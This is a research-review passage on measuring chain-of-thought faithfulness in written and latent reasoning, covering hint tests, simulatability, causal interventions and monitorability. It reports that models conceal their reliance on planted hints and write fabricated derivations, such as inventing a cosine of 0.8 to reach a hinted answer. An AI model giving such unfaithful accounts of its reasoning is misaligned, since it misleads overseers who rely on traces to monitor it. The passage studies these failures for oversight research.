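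Averages can be just as unnatural, because the average of many valid states may not itself be valid. Vectors from ordinary text are no better a reference for what is normal, since Zhang and colleagues found that processed latent states lie far from the model's word embeddings. A state from another problem doesn't fit the question, but it is at least one the model could have produced.

Swapping text traces can mislead mainly because it creates a conflict between the trace and the prompt, and less because the input is strange. A trace from another question ends with that question's answer, and a model that follows its trace will copy it. The high flip rates for swapped text show that the model follows the trace over the prompt when they conflict. In an ordinary run the two usually agree, so the model might have reached the same answer from the prompt alone.

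Placebo changes of the same size elsewhere in the input help to distinguish the effects of damaging the model from those of removing information. Testing a specific prediction is even better. A damaged model could give almost any wrong answer to Carmen's problem, so if copying one state from the nine-sudoku run made the model answer exactly 75, damage would be an unlikely explanation.

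## Faithfulness of a trace

Changing the 40 in Carmen's solution can show that the answer depends on that line, but not that the line is true. The invented model that adds ten to every number it writes depends completely on its trace, but the trace is false when read as ordinary English. To test faithfulness, a researcher has to compare a trace's description of the computation with the computation itself, and nobody can yet describe the whole computation of a large model.

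Researchers have made part of this comparison for a simple sum. Lindsey and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Some of its internal features worked like a lookup table (something near 36 plus something near 60), while others did the addition. When the model had to explain how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. A reader would have no reason to doubt that explanation, but it doesn't match what Lindsey and colleagues found inside the model.

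Many researchers rely on traces without such a check. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument would fail if the traces were unfaithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### What an exact test would require

The ideal behind Barez and colleagues' four requirements is a trace that forms a correct causal abstraction of the computation. Carmen's three lines describe a small causal model with a crossword time $X$, a sudoku time $Y$ and a total $X + Y$. For this to be a correct abstraction, the language model must have hidden states that play the roles of $X$ and $Y$, and changing those states must have the effects that the small model predicts. Let $M(Y \leftarrow y)$ be the answer after an experimenter overwrites the states for $Y$ with ones that stand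 for $y$ minutes. The three lines then require that

$$M(Y \leftarrow y) = 30 + y \quad \text{and} \quad M(X \leftarrow x) = x + 40$$

for all the values that the experimenter tries. Copying a state from the nine-sudoku run and getting 75 would confirm one instance.

The experimenter first has to find the right states. A flexible enough search may find states that fit by chance, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. Models may also reach a result in several ways at once, as in Barez and colleagues' example of √144, which a model might recall, calculate and match to similar problems. If an experimenter blocks one route, another can take over, so the test may fail even though the trace correctly describes one of the routes. The test can detect a hidden influence, such as the tutor's remark, only if the experimenter includes prompts that contain it.

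*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that we cannot calibrate a faithfulness measure without a known true account of the model's reasoning. Every practical test is therefore a substitute that captures part of the ideal.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the researcher knows one cause of the answer because they put it there.

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question in the usual way.
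2. The researcher adds a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each trace acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint.

Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the favoured position, and their explanations never mentioned the position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks, while the models wrote detailed justifications for wrong answers.

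*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, its reasoning mentioned this about 25% of the time, and the figure for DeepSeek-R1 was about 39%. Another 2025 study, by Chua and Evans, reported 59% for R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same developer. The 20-point gap between the two R1 figures suggests that the score depends heavily on the choice of hints, questions and judge. All of these models are much older than current systems.

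### Whether a silent trace is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava ran several experiments in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* to support the objection that hint tests mistake incomplete traces for unfaithful ones. They first reproduced the usual result, using three models of three to eight billion parameters, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. Among the traces where a model switched its answer, the judge found no acknowledgement of the hint in at least 80%.

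Zaman and Srivastava's judge, GPT-OSS 20B, agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the traces it marked as acknowledging the hint did so, and it caught only 31% of those that did. If all three figures describe the same sample, about 16% of the traces acknowledged the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with about 84% of the labels. The judge's false positives and false negatives nearly cancel, so it would have put the overall rate at about 14%, but its label for any single trace is unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava's conclusions held when they repeated their main comparisons using only traces with none of the hint's words.

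They then applied other tests to the silent traces. Replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. Another test alters the model's weights to make it forget the content of one step, then checks whether its answer without a trace changes. For the three-billion-parameter Llama model, at least half of the traces that qualified for this test had a step that changed the answer when forgotten. These results concern causal relevance rather than faithfulness. The forgetting test also counts a whole trace as passing if any one step passes, which favours long traces.

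Their next argument is that a model that leaves out a hint in one trace may mention it in another. They sampled 128 traces per question. If $n$ of these switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of the $n$ mention the hint, the probability that a random set of $k$ contains at least one mention is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over questions. With $n = 20$ and $c = 2$, a single trace mentions the hint 10% of the time, but a set of 16 includes a mention about 97% of the time.

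For the professor hint, this score reached nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$ for one small model and stayed below 0.5 for the other two. It barely rose for hints hidden in the prompt's metadata or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava interpret this difference as evidence that the professor hint shapes the reasoning in every run, but the model only sometimes mentions it. They argue that the curves would rise in similar ways if the mentions were random.

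However, the score cannot fall as $k$ grows, and a score of 0.9 at $k = 16$ requires a mention rate of only about 13% per trace if all questions are alike. A mention rate near zero gives a nearly flat curve. The contrast might therefore show only that models mention professors more often than metadata. A high score at $k = 16$ is also little reassurance to someone who reads only the one trace that a deployed model produced.

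Their third argument measures how much of the hint's effect passes through the text. Let $x$ be the original prompt and $c$ its trace, $x_h$ the prompt with the hint and $c_h$ its trace, which doesn't mention the hint. With $p_h$ as the probability of the hinted answer,

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

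Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.05 with neither the hint nor its trace, 0.25 with only the hint, and 0.45 with only the trace that the hint produced. Subtracting the 0.05 baseline gives a direct effect of 0.20 and an indirect effect of 0.40. In the experiments with the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on every dataset. The direct effect was usually larger for the metadata hint, which reveals the answer.

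So these traces did influence the model's answers. But the result also fits a worrying explanation, in which the hint leads the model to write arguments for C, and those arguments then lead it to answer C. A reader would see the arguments but not why the model wrote them instead of arguments for another option.

Barez and colleagues reply that hint tests are still useful as a warning, because a low rate of acknowledging the hint is a sign of unfaithful traces. A high rate doesn't guarantee that the other steps affect the answer, or that the trace mentions every important influence.

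Detecting a false account takes a closer look at what the trace says than detecting an omission does. In another example from Lindsey and colleagues' work, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, which led to 4. Tracing its internal features showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to find 0.8. The written derivation is unfaithful even in the narrow sense, since it presents an invented number as the result of a calculation.

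### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers can also test whether a trace helps someone predict the model's output, a property called simulatability. In the simplest version, a reader predicts the output for a question with and without the trace, and the score is how much the trace improves accuracy. A trace that only states the answer, such as "the answer is 70", scores well because it makes prediction easy, but it doesn't explain how the model reached that answer.

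In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a score that controls for this leakage. One way to do this is to check whether the reader can name the output from the trace alone, without the question, and to score the traces that leak separately from the rest. Suppose 80 of 100 traces leak the output and raise the reader's accuracy from 50% to 100%, while the other 20 raise it from 50% to 60%. The overall gain is 42 points, but the average of the two groups, weighted equally, is 30, and the traces that don't leak raise accuracy by only 10. Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that help an observer, with a penalty for leakage, and found that this could improve the adjusted score.

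Reasoning traces usually end by stating the answer, so nearly all of them leak. A better test is to ask the reader about a different input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formalises this as counterfactual simulatability. A person sees an input $x$, the model's explanation $e_x$ and its output, then infers what the model $M$ would output for an altered input $x'$. Their inference is $h_{e_x}(x')$, or $\bot$ if the explanation doesn't allow one. Precision is the share of inferences that are correct:

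$$\text{precision} = \Pr\big(h_{e_x}(x') = M(x') \;\big|\; h_{e_x}(x') \neq \bot\big)$$

The other measure, generality, is how much the explanation reveals about the model's reasoning on inputs other than the original. An explanation could be precise about a few near-identical questions but have little generality.

The test needs a baseline, because a capable reader can often predict the output without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares the predictions that human users and model judges make before and after they see the explanations. The 2023 study ran the prediction task only once, with the explanations.

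### Altered versions of Carmen's problem

Three of the invented models described earlier print the same three lines for Carmen's problem. The first recalls the answer from its training data, the second does the sums inside its layers before it writes, and the third adopts the tutor's figure if that figure is less than ten minutes from its own total. Suppose a reader sees the three lines and predicts that the model will follow the same steps on two altered prompts. One gives Carmen nine sudokus instead of eight, and the other keeps the same puzzles but has the tutor suggest 65. Assume that the first model overlooks the extra sudoku and recalls the familiar answer.

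| | Nine sudokus | Tutor suggests 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's prediction from the trace | 75 | 70 |
| Derivation after recall | 70 | 70 |
| Accurate report with no causal role | 75 | 70 |
| Missing hint (the original tutor suggested 75) | 75 | 65 |

Adding the extra sudoku exposes the model that recalls its answer. It doesn't expose the model that follows the tutor, because that model's own total now happens to equal the tutor's 75. Changing the tutor's figure exposes the second model but not the first. A trace can therefore pass an altered-input test just because nobody thought of the alteration that would expose it. The accurate report passes both tests, as it should, since they don't measure whether the trace affects the answer.

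A reader who can multiply would make the same predictions without the trace, so the trace's contribution is zero in every row. The test can measure a contribution only when the model does something the reader wouldn't otherwise expect.

Good predictions don't prove that a trace is true, either. If the third model wrote "I always go with the tutor's figure", a reader could correctly predict its answers for 65, 72 and 78. The statement would still be false, and the reader would discover this only with a figure far from the total, such as 200.

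### Training traces to support prediction

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used altered inputs to train models as well as to test them. Their main experiments used GPT-OSS 120B and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A separate model, the simulator, predicts the trained model's answer to an altered question, once given the original trace and once given only the original answer. The trace is actively helpful if the prediction is right only with it, and actively harmful if the prediction is right only without it.

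In one set of experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the altered question leaves it out. The simulator must infer from the trace whether the cue changed the answer. When a trace misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it to state how the cue influenced the answer, making up to ten attempts. Training then makes successful traces more likely and misleading ones less likely, but doesn't penalise the model for following the cue.

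Most cues don't change the answer, so a simulator could reach high accuracy by always predicting no influence. Hase and Potts instead report

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$$

which is zero for that strategy. Training raised GPT-OSS 120B's score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. The simulator's score without the trace hardly changed, so the improvement came from the text. The low false alarm rate matters because the rewriting procedure could have taught the model to blame the cue every time.

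In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model answers no, saying the offence is minor. The printed trace repeats the user's opinion without giving it as a reason, although Hase and Potts comment that the trace doesn't mention it. After training, the model first argues that the answer is yes, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers no. A simulator can now predict that the model would have said yes without the user's opinion.

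Results were weaker for cues that argue against an option, such as a fake note that an answer is incorrect. Training raised the Qwen model's score from 53% to 57% on these cues, and from 34% to 72% on cues that favour an option. Describing the test in the Qwen model's prompt, without training, also helped, but its score with the best prompt was still 25 points lower than after training.

The other set of experiments used more general alterations, such as asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. To make the trace matter, Hase and Potts selected questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the right answer. Before training, the trace improved the simulator's accuracy by about 1.5 points on SNLI and on a set of questions about justice. Training raised the improvement to 2.4 points on SNLI and 3 points on the justice questions. On two other datasets, accuracy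 rose because the model's answers became easier to predict without the trace. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the cue experiments and these general ones, so a model can learn to report one kind of influence without disclosing more of its reasoning in general.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful self-description as consistency between what a model writes about itself and how it behaves on related inputs. They note that training can achieve this by changing either the description or the behaviour to match the other. A consistency score alone doesn't show which one changed, so Hase and Potts's comparison with a simulator that sees only the answer is useful.

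### Removing concepts that two runs share

The tests above use only the model's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues compare the internal features that are active when the model answers directly with those active when it answers after writing a trace. They extract these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a hidden state from a few features in a large dictionary. Many of the features each respond to a single recognisable theme, so Wang and colleagues treat them as concepts.

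The model answers a question immediately and then again after writing a trace. At a chosen layer, the researchers take the hidden state at the answer position from each run and encode both with the same autoencoder. They subtract the contribution of the concepts active in both runs from the direct run's state $r$, which gives $r'$, and measure how much the probability of the answer $\hat{y}$ drops:

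$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 before the change and 0.25 after it, $\Delta p$ is 0.65. Wang and colleagues interpret a large drop as evidence of a faithful trace, because the trace engages the concepts that support the answer.

They ran the test on five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The average drop across layers ranged from 0.04 to 0.92. The table gives results for school science questions (ARC-Easy) and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K). The control removes randomly chosen concepts that were active only in the direct run.

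| Model | ARC-Easy, shared | ARC-Easy, control | GSM8K, shared | GSM8K, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Wang and colleagues describe the control drops as close to zero, but for Llama they are about half as large as the main effect. The Llama control was also a weaker test. On ARC-Easy, the model averaged 13.5 shared concepts and only 5.2 active in the direct run alone, so the control usually couldn't remove as many. The evidence for Gemma and Qwen on the science questions is much stronger. Removing the same number of the most active concepts had about the same effect as removing the shared ones, perhaps because they are often the same concepts.

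The test covers only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. This prevents gains in ability from affecting the score, but it also excludes every case in which the trace changed the answer.

A more serious problem is that the calculation never uses the meaning of the trace's words. A model that recalls Carmen's answer in both runs could have the same "recalled 70" concept active each time. Removing it would cause a large drop, even though the printed derivation was false. Conversely, a model might add up the times step by step in its trace but guess well when it answers directly. The two runs might then share few concepts, so a true trace would get a low score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures the reuse of internal features and doesn't settle whether a trace is faithful. They also found that concepts with a large effect on the answer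 don't always appear in the text.

The score also doesn't agree closely with other measures. For Llama on a set of logic questions, its correlation was about 0.10 with tests that edit the trace and 0.25 with the forgetting test. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the measures are complementary. The correlation was 0.30 with a score for the mismatch between a model's internal circuits and its text. A higher mismatch is supposed to mean a less faithful trace, so this correlation should be negative unless they reversed the sign. Measures that disagree this much can't all be good proxies for the same property.

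### Whether a latent state can be faithful

Wang and colleagues' score could in principle apply to a model that reasons in vectors, since it doesn't depend on what the trace means. But whether a latent trace can be faithful depends on whether it expresses a claim. Barez and colleagues define faithfulness as a property of an explanation, and a latent state is part of the computation that an explanation would describe. If $z_5$ holds Carmen's 40, it resembles a number in a pocket calculator's memory, which may be wrong but doesn't describe how the calculator works.

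On this view, only a readout can be faithful or unfaithful, because a readout such as "This state holds 40, the result of 5 × 8" is a claim that experiments can support or refute. Different decoders can produce a true readout and a false one from the same state. When two decoders gave opposite results for Huginn's hidden states, the conflict was between their readouts rather than within the states.

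The main reason to doubt this view is that a state's content doesn't seem to come from the decoder. If later steps add whatever $z_5$ holds to the crossword time, then $z_5$ stands for the sudoku time inside the model, whether or not anyone decodes it. The state can also misrepresent that time, as when a model miscalculates 5 × 8 and stores 45. Some philosophers similarly explain the content of mental states by how the rest of the system uses them.

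This objection is right about content, but it doesn't show that the state can be unfaithful. Later steps use a claim about Carmen's puzzles, and a wrong 45 is a mistake about the puzzles. If a written trace contains 5 × 8 = 45 and later steps use the 45, the trace is faithful despite the error, and the same standard should apply to the latent state.

A written trace can be unfaithful because what readers take it to mean can differ from how the model uses it. In the model that adds ten to every number it writes, readers take a written 50 to mean 50 minutes, but the model uses it as 40. A latent state has no meaning to readers until someone supplies a readout, so until then no reader's interpretation can conflict with how the model uses it.

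A possible exception is a latent state that records how the model obtained a result, for example whether it calculated the 40 or copied it from the prompt, if a later step uses that record to determine whether to check the number. Such a state would represent the model's own computation and could misrepresent it. Ferreira and colleagues' probes for a hint's influence don't show whether later steps use such a record. An experimenter could test this by changing the suspected record while leaving the number alone, and checking whether the model becomes more or less likely to recalculate.

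Each part of a readout needs its own evidence. Suppose SIM-CoT's auxiliary decoder turns $z_5$ into "5 × 8 = 40". Altered prompts, like those Dilgren and Wiegreffe used to verify decoded steps, can show that the decoded number changes as multiplication predicts, and patching can show that the answer depends on that number. Neither test shows that the model multiplied at $z_5$, since it may have done so earlier and stored only the result there. The decoder writes a complete equation in both cases. The readout may therefore be faithful about the state holding 40 and the answer depending on it, but not about where the multiplication happens.

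## Measures that apply to both text and continuous states

Few of the measures described so far can show how much legibility a model loses by reasoning in latent states instead of text. Researchers designed most of them for one kind of trace and then adapted them to the other, and the adapted test often uses a different reader, makes a larger edit or lacks a baseline. A gap between the scores may therefore come from differences between the tests rather than between the traces.

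### What equal application requires

A measure treats text and continuous states equally when it meets five conditions:

- *Definition without words.* The measure has to make sense for a trace that contains no words. Counting how often the answer changes when a researcher deletes the trace does. Counting how many sentences a reader can follow doesn't.
- *Equal readers.* Any reader in the test needs the same ability, the same training and the same access to the model for both forms. If a language model reads the text and a linear probe reads the vectors, the scores compare the readers as well as the traces.
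- *Matched interventions.* An edit to the written trace should be as large as the edit to the latent one.
- *Shared baselines.* Both forms need scores for the same controls, such as an empty trace or a trace from another problem.
- *Neutral standard.* Neither form can serve as the answer key for the other.

Published comparisons often miss at least one of these. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, checked whether every intermediate result from a GSM8K solution appeared in the right order in a decoded latent trace. Their latent model passed on 48.6% of questions and CODI on 38.5%. But they decoded their model's states with a trained three-billion-parameter decoder and CODI's with vocabulary projection. They also required complete numbers from the decoder but accepted a matching first token from the projection, so it isn't clear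 which model the test favoured.

Their control was a model trained to answer immediately, which they read at six inserted pause positions. It passed on only 3.8% of questions, but Aswal and colleagues' pause-token model matched intermediate results more often than CODI did. Unlike the first control, the pause-token model had learned from written steps, so a control can score reassuringly low just because it was trained differently.

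The neutral standard is easy to overlook when the text looks like the obvious reference. When Chang and colleagues found latent states geometrically similar to the hidden states behind written steps, they called the latent vectors "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process". But a latent state that held the right number in an unfamiliar arrangement would have scored badly on their similarity test, while one that closely copied a misleading written trace would have scored well.

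Matching the size of interventions is the hardest condition to meet, because text and vectors have no common unit. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) limits the information in a latent state to its number of dimensions times the bits each dimension can reliably hold. At one reliable bit per dimension, a GPT-2 state could hold 768 bits, as much as 49 tokens at just under 16 bits each. Ouali and colleagues' written-steps model generated only about 28 tokens per GSM8K question, including the answer, so zeroing one latent state could remove anything from almost nothing to the equivalent of a whole written solution.

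Intervening on the whole trace avoids the problem of units. For partial edits, the replacement should at least resemble what the model normally receives. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that replacing latent states with random noise of the same mean and standard deviation barely changed the model's answers to questions about images. The equivalent for text would replace each token with a random one, sampled according to how often each token occurs in the model's own traces.

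### Taking each measure through the conditions

| Measure | Fit for both forms? | Condition at stake | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric rating | No | Definition without words | Every level of the scale describes text, so a rating of a decoded latent trace describes the decoder's output |
| Decoder accuracy | Only on hidden states | Equal readers | Text already displays the target, so the decoder has to read the hidden states behind the words |
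| Similarity to the hidden states of written steps | No | Neutral standard | The written trace is the answer key |
| Substitution score $R(\mathbf{T})$ | No | Neutral standard | The written reasoning scores 100% by definition |
| Resampling a step (advantage) | Rarely | Matched interventions | Coconut and CODI involve no randomness, so every new sample is identical |
| Simulatability | With a trained predictor | Equal readers | A person can predict from text but needs a readout to predict from vectors |
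| Truncation | Yes | Matched interventions | A written step and a latent state may hold different amounts |
| Swapping in another problem's trace | Yes | Shared baselines | Both forms should receive a trace that the model itself produced |
| Blocking attention to the trace | Yes | Matched interventions | The two traces occupy different numbers of positions |
| Probes on activations | Yes | Equal readers | Both forms need the same probe design, labels and control task |

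Decoder accuracy can be measured for text by using the model's hidden states, but the result isn't necessarily informative. Li and colleagues fed DeepSeek-14B its own security analyses and trained probes on the hidden states to detect whether each analysis contained a given reasoning step. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance, but a classifier that used only the text did about as well. The probes also had no greater advantage over the text classifier on the model's own analyses than on analyses written by a different model, so they may have detected only what the model had just read. A better target is something that isn't in the text yet, such as Carmen's 40 at a position before the model writes it.

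For truncation, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-mode models come closest to treating text and latent states equally, because a single model learned all three modes from the same data. The units still differ, since in a two-step problem a researcher can cut the written trace at only three points (after no steps, one or both) but a six-state latent trace at seven. The last written equation also contains the answer, so cutting it removes more than cutting a latent state that only leads up to the answer.

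Blocking attention works for both written and latent reasoning if the block covers every path from the trace to the answer. In a latent model, the closing marker attends to the latent states and can pass their content to the answer. In a written trace, the words "The answer is" can do the same. Like patching, this test needs a control intervention elsewhere in the input.

Resampling requires randomness, which Coconut, CODI and PCCoT, a related model that refines all its latent states together, lack. To get different answers from these models, Ouali and colleagues added random noise to the finished latent trace. They chose the largest amount of noise that kept accuracy within two points on a validation set. For Coconut, this noise was twice as large as the trace, which suggests that the trace's exact contents made little difference to the model's answers. With the noise added, the share of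 questions answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts was at most five points higher than the share answered correctly in a single noise-free attempt.

Their own model, FLaRe, is easier to resample. It refines random noise into a latent trace over several steps, so each starting point can produce a different trace. When the decoder supplied the answers, 16 attempts raised the same share from 61.2% to 77.8%. But FLaRe refines all eight of its latent vectors at once, so new samples can't start just before a particular latent step. A researcher could resample the whole trace but couldn't estimate the advantage of a single latent step, which would require a model that samples them one at a time, as CoLaR does.

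Looped models such as Huginn are harder still, because their intermediate work has no positions of its own. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) states that researchers cannot manipulate the latent process the way they edit a written trace, and instead measures how far the answers decoded after successive loops agree. Someone with the model's weights could overwrite the hidden states between loops, but a full swap would also replace the states at the prompt's positions, so nothing of the original question would remain to conflict with the new states.

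### Which trace to swap in

A swap test can make latent states look essential or irrelevant, depending on what replaces them. *CALR* (2026) describes a continuous latent reasoner, RoT, whose accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.01 when the researchers removed its latent states or replaced them with random values. Accuracy was 0.42 with states from another example and 0.43 with one constant set of states. The model needed familiar input at those positions, but that input did not have to contain information about the problem.

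FLaRe showed the opposite pattern. After the first stage of its training, it answered 55.3% of GSM8K questions correctly with its own trace, 47.4% with an average trace, 40.6% with no trace and 5.9% with a trace from another question. Accuracy therefore drops by about 8, 15 or 49 points depending on the control, so a comparison between text and latent states should use the same control for both.

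The effect of a replacement depends on its position, even when the kind of replacement stays the same. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* reports an experiment on CODI with pairs of prompts that shared their last input but had different intermediate results. Copying the hidden states at one position from the first prompt's run into the second's changed the second's answer to the first's in 90.1% of cases at the marker that opens the latent span, 71.5% at the second latent position, and 0.5% at the fifth. A comparison that edited only a late latent state and an early written step would therefore find a large difference between latent and written reasoning because of position alone.

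Ouali and colleagues replaced a question's reasoning trace with one from a similar question, so that a model following the new trace should give a specific wrong answer. One question asks how old Ann's brother will be in three years if Ann is 9 and he is twice her age, and the answer is 21. In the "twin" question Ann is 8, and the answer is 19. They ran a model on the twin, put the resulting trace into the original question, and checked the answer. An answer of 19 matches the trace, and 21 matches the question. They did this for 824 pairs, with versions of the same one-billion-parameter Llama model.

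| Model | Followed the trace, all pairs | Followed the trace, pairs the model could solve |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 68.4% |
| PCCoT | 27.7% | 62.3% |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 19.2% |
| FLaRe, first training stage | 39.7% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, second training stage | 37.3% | 76.1% |

The middle column puts the latent models at a disadvantage because the written-steps model received a correct solution that the researchers had recalculated from the dataset, while each latent model received whatever it had produced for the twin, right or wrong. The right-hand column corrects for this by counting only the pairs in which the model answered both questions correctly without intervention. This reduces the gap between written steps and CODI from 65 points to 32.

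The comparison is still somewhat unequal. The written solution ends with 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 3 = 19, so the model only has to copy the 19, whereas a latent model may leave the last addition until it answers. The rows of the right-hand column also cover different sets of pairs, because the models solve different questions. A stricter test would have the written-steps model produce its own solution to the twin and would use only pairs that every model can solve.

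Even so, the twin test shows much more dependence on latent states than Zhang and colleagues found when they swapped traces between unrelated multiple-choice questions. Their models used Coconut, which also has the lowest score on the twin test. CODI scores much higher, which is evidence against treating all latent reasoning as equally causally relevant.

### Monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from what it can observe of a model. The monitor may be a person, a language model or a probe. Ferreira and colleagues credit the idea to Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), among others. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability doesn't require the trace to reflect the model's reasons. If a model always wrote unusually long derivations when it copied an answer, a monitor could detect the copying from their length, even though every derivation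 was false.

The definition of monitorability does not mention words, and the behaviour being monitored provides the same standard for written and latent reasoning. Monitorability is therefore one of the few properties that researchers can compare directly between the two forms. Unlike simulatability, it concerns a behaviour rather than the model's next output.

A monitorability score depends on the monitor used and means little without a baseline. In Li and colleagues' study of hints attributed to an authority, a monitor with access to the reasoning correctly identified which answers had changed on a small, balanced set of cases. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the test provided no evidence that the reasoning had helped the monitor.

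### Four training regimes with one base model

Ferreira and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far. They compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained to answer immediately, write out steps, reason with CODI, or reason with SIM-CoT. For mathematics, they used GSM8k-Aug and the published CODI and SIM-CoT models. For question answering, they trained all four versions on ECQA, which contains commonsense questions with explanations written by people.

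The monitors had to detect when a model relied on a hint. Each prompt ended with a remark in which the user guessed the answer, always correctly. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the remark and a different answer without it. The monitors saw only the run with the remark. Ferreira and colleagues used correct hints because wrong ones would have made the task too easy. A model rarely arrives at a randomly chosen wrong answer by itself, so a monitor could infer reliance just from seeing the model give the hinted wrong answer.

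The original models used hints to different extents. On GSM8K, CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained every model further until it exploited the hints, and saved versions along the way that relied on them to different degrees. By the end, accuracy with the hint was above 93% in every regime, and accuracy without it had dropped by less than three percentage points.

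They scored the monitors with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case of reliance gets a higher score from the monitor than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(Z_+ > Z_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(Z_+ = Z_-)$$

$Z_+$ and $Z_-$ are the scores for the two cases. The measure doesn't depend on how common reliance is, so it suits models that rely on hints at different rates.

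The simplest monitor, exact match, flags an answer whenever it equals the hint. It flags every case where the model relied on the hint, so its AUROC is $1 - q/2$, where $q$ is the share of the remaining cases that it also flags. For CODI on mathematics, the AUROC was about 0.62, so the monitor also flagged about 76% of the cases without reliance. Most of these are questions the model could answer correctly without the hint.

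The other monitors were a prompted language model, language models fine-tuned to detect reliance, and probes on the hidden states at the answer. The fine-tuned monitors read the question with its hint and whatever text the model produced. For latent models, some also read the latent states through vocabulary projection or SIM-CoT's auxiliary decoder. The table gives average scores as mathematics / question answering. They are calculated from the scores on unfamiliar datasets and the average changes that Ferreira and colleagues report, so they are accurate only to about 0.01.

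| Training | Exact match | Fine-tuned, visible text | Fine-tuned, with projection | Fine-tuned, with decoder | Probe at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.74 / 0.58 | 0.87 / 0.71 | – | – | 0.91 / 0.94 |
| Written steps | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.92 / 0.68 | – | – | 0.91 / 0.81 |
| CODI | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.89 / 0.77 | – | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.78 |

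### Why written steps helped in mathematics only

On mathematics, the monitor that read written steps did better than the monitors that saw only the latent models' answers. Ferreira and colleagues traced this to contradictions between the steps and the answer. In one trace, the model calculated 20 − 4 = 16 and 16 / 20 × 100 = 80, then answered 60. The answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases with reliance and 4% of cases without it.

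In question answering, a mismatch means that the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option. In one example, the reasoning argued that people keep a comforter in the bedroom, but the model chose the living room. Mismatches occurred in 26% of cases with reliance and 7% without it. Several lines of reasoning can support the same everyday answer, so a model can often write a plausible argument for the hinted option.

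A monitor that only flagged mismatches would have an AUROC of $(1 + 0.79 - 0.04)/2 \approx 0.88$ in mathematics and $(1 + 0.26 - 0.07)/2 \approx 0.60$ in question answering. The prompted language model scored about 0.88 and 0.67. In mathematics, it could therefore have reached its score using only the last line of the reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues also tested directly whether mismatches explain the monitors' scores. When they replaced the reasoning in cases of reliance with reasoning from a random question, which forced a mismatch, the fine-tuned monitor's average score in question answering rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

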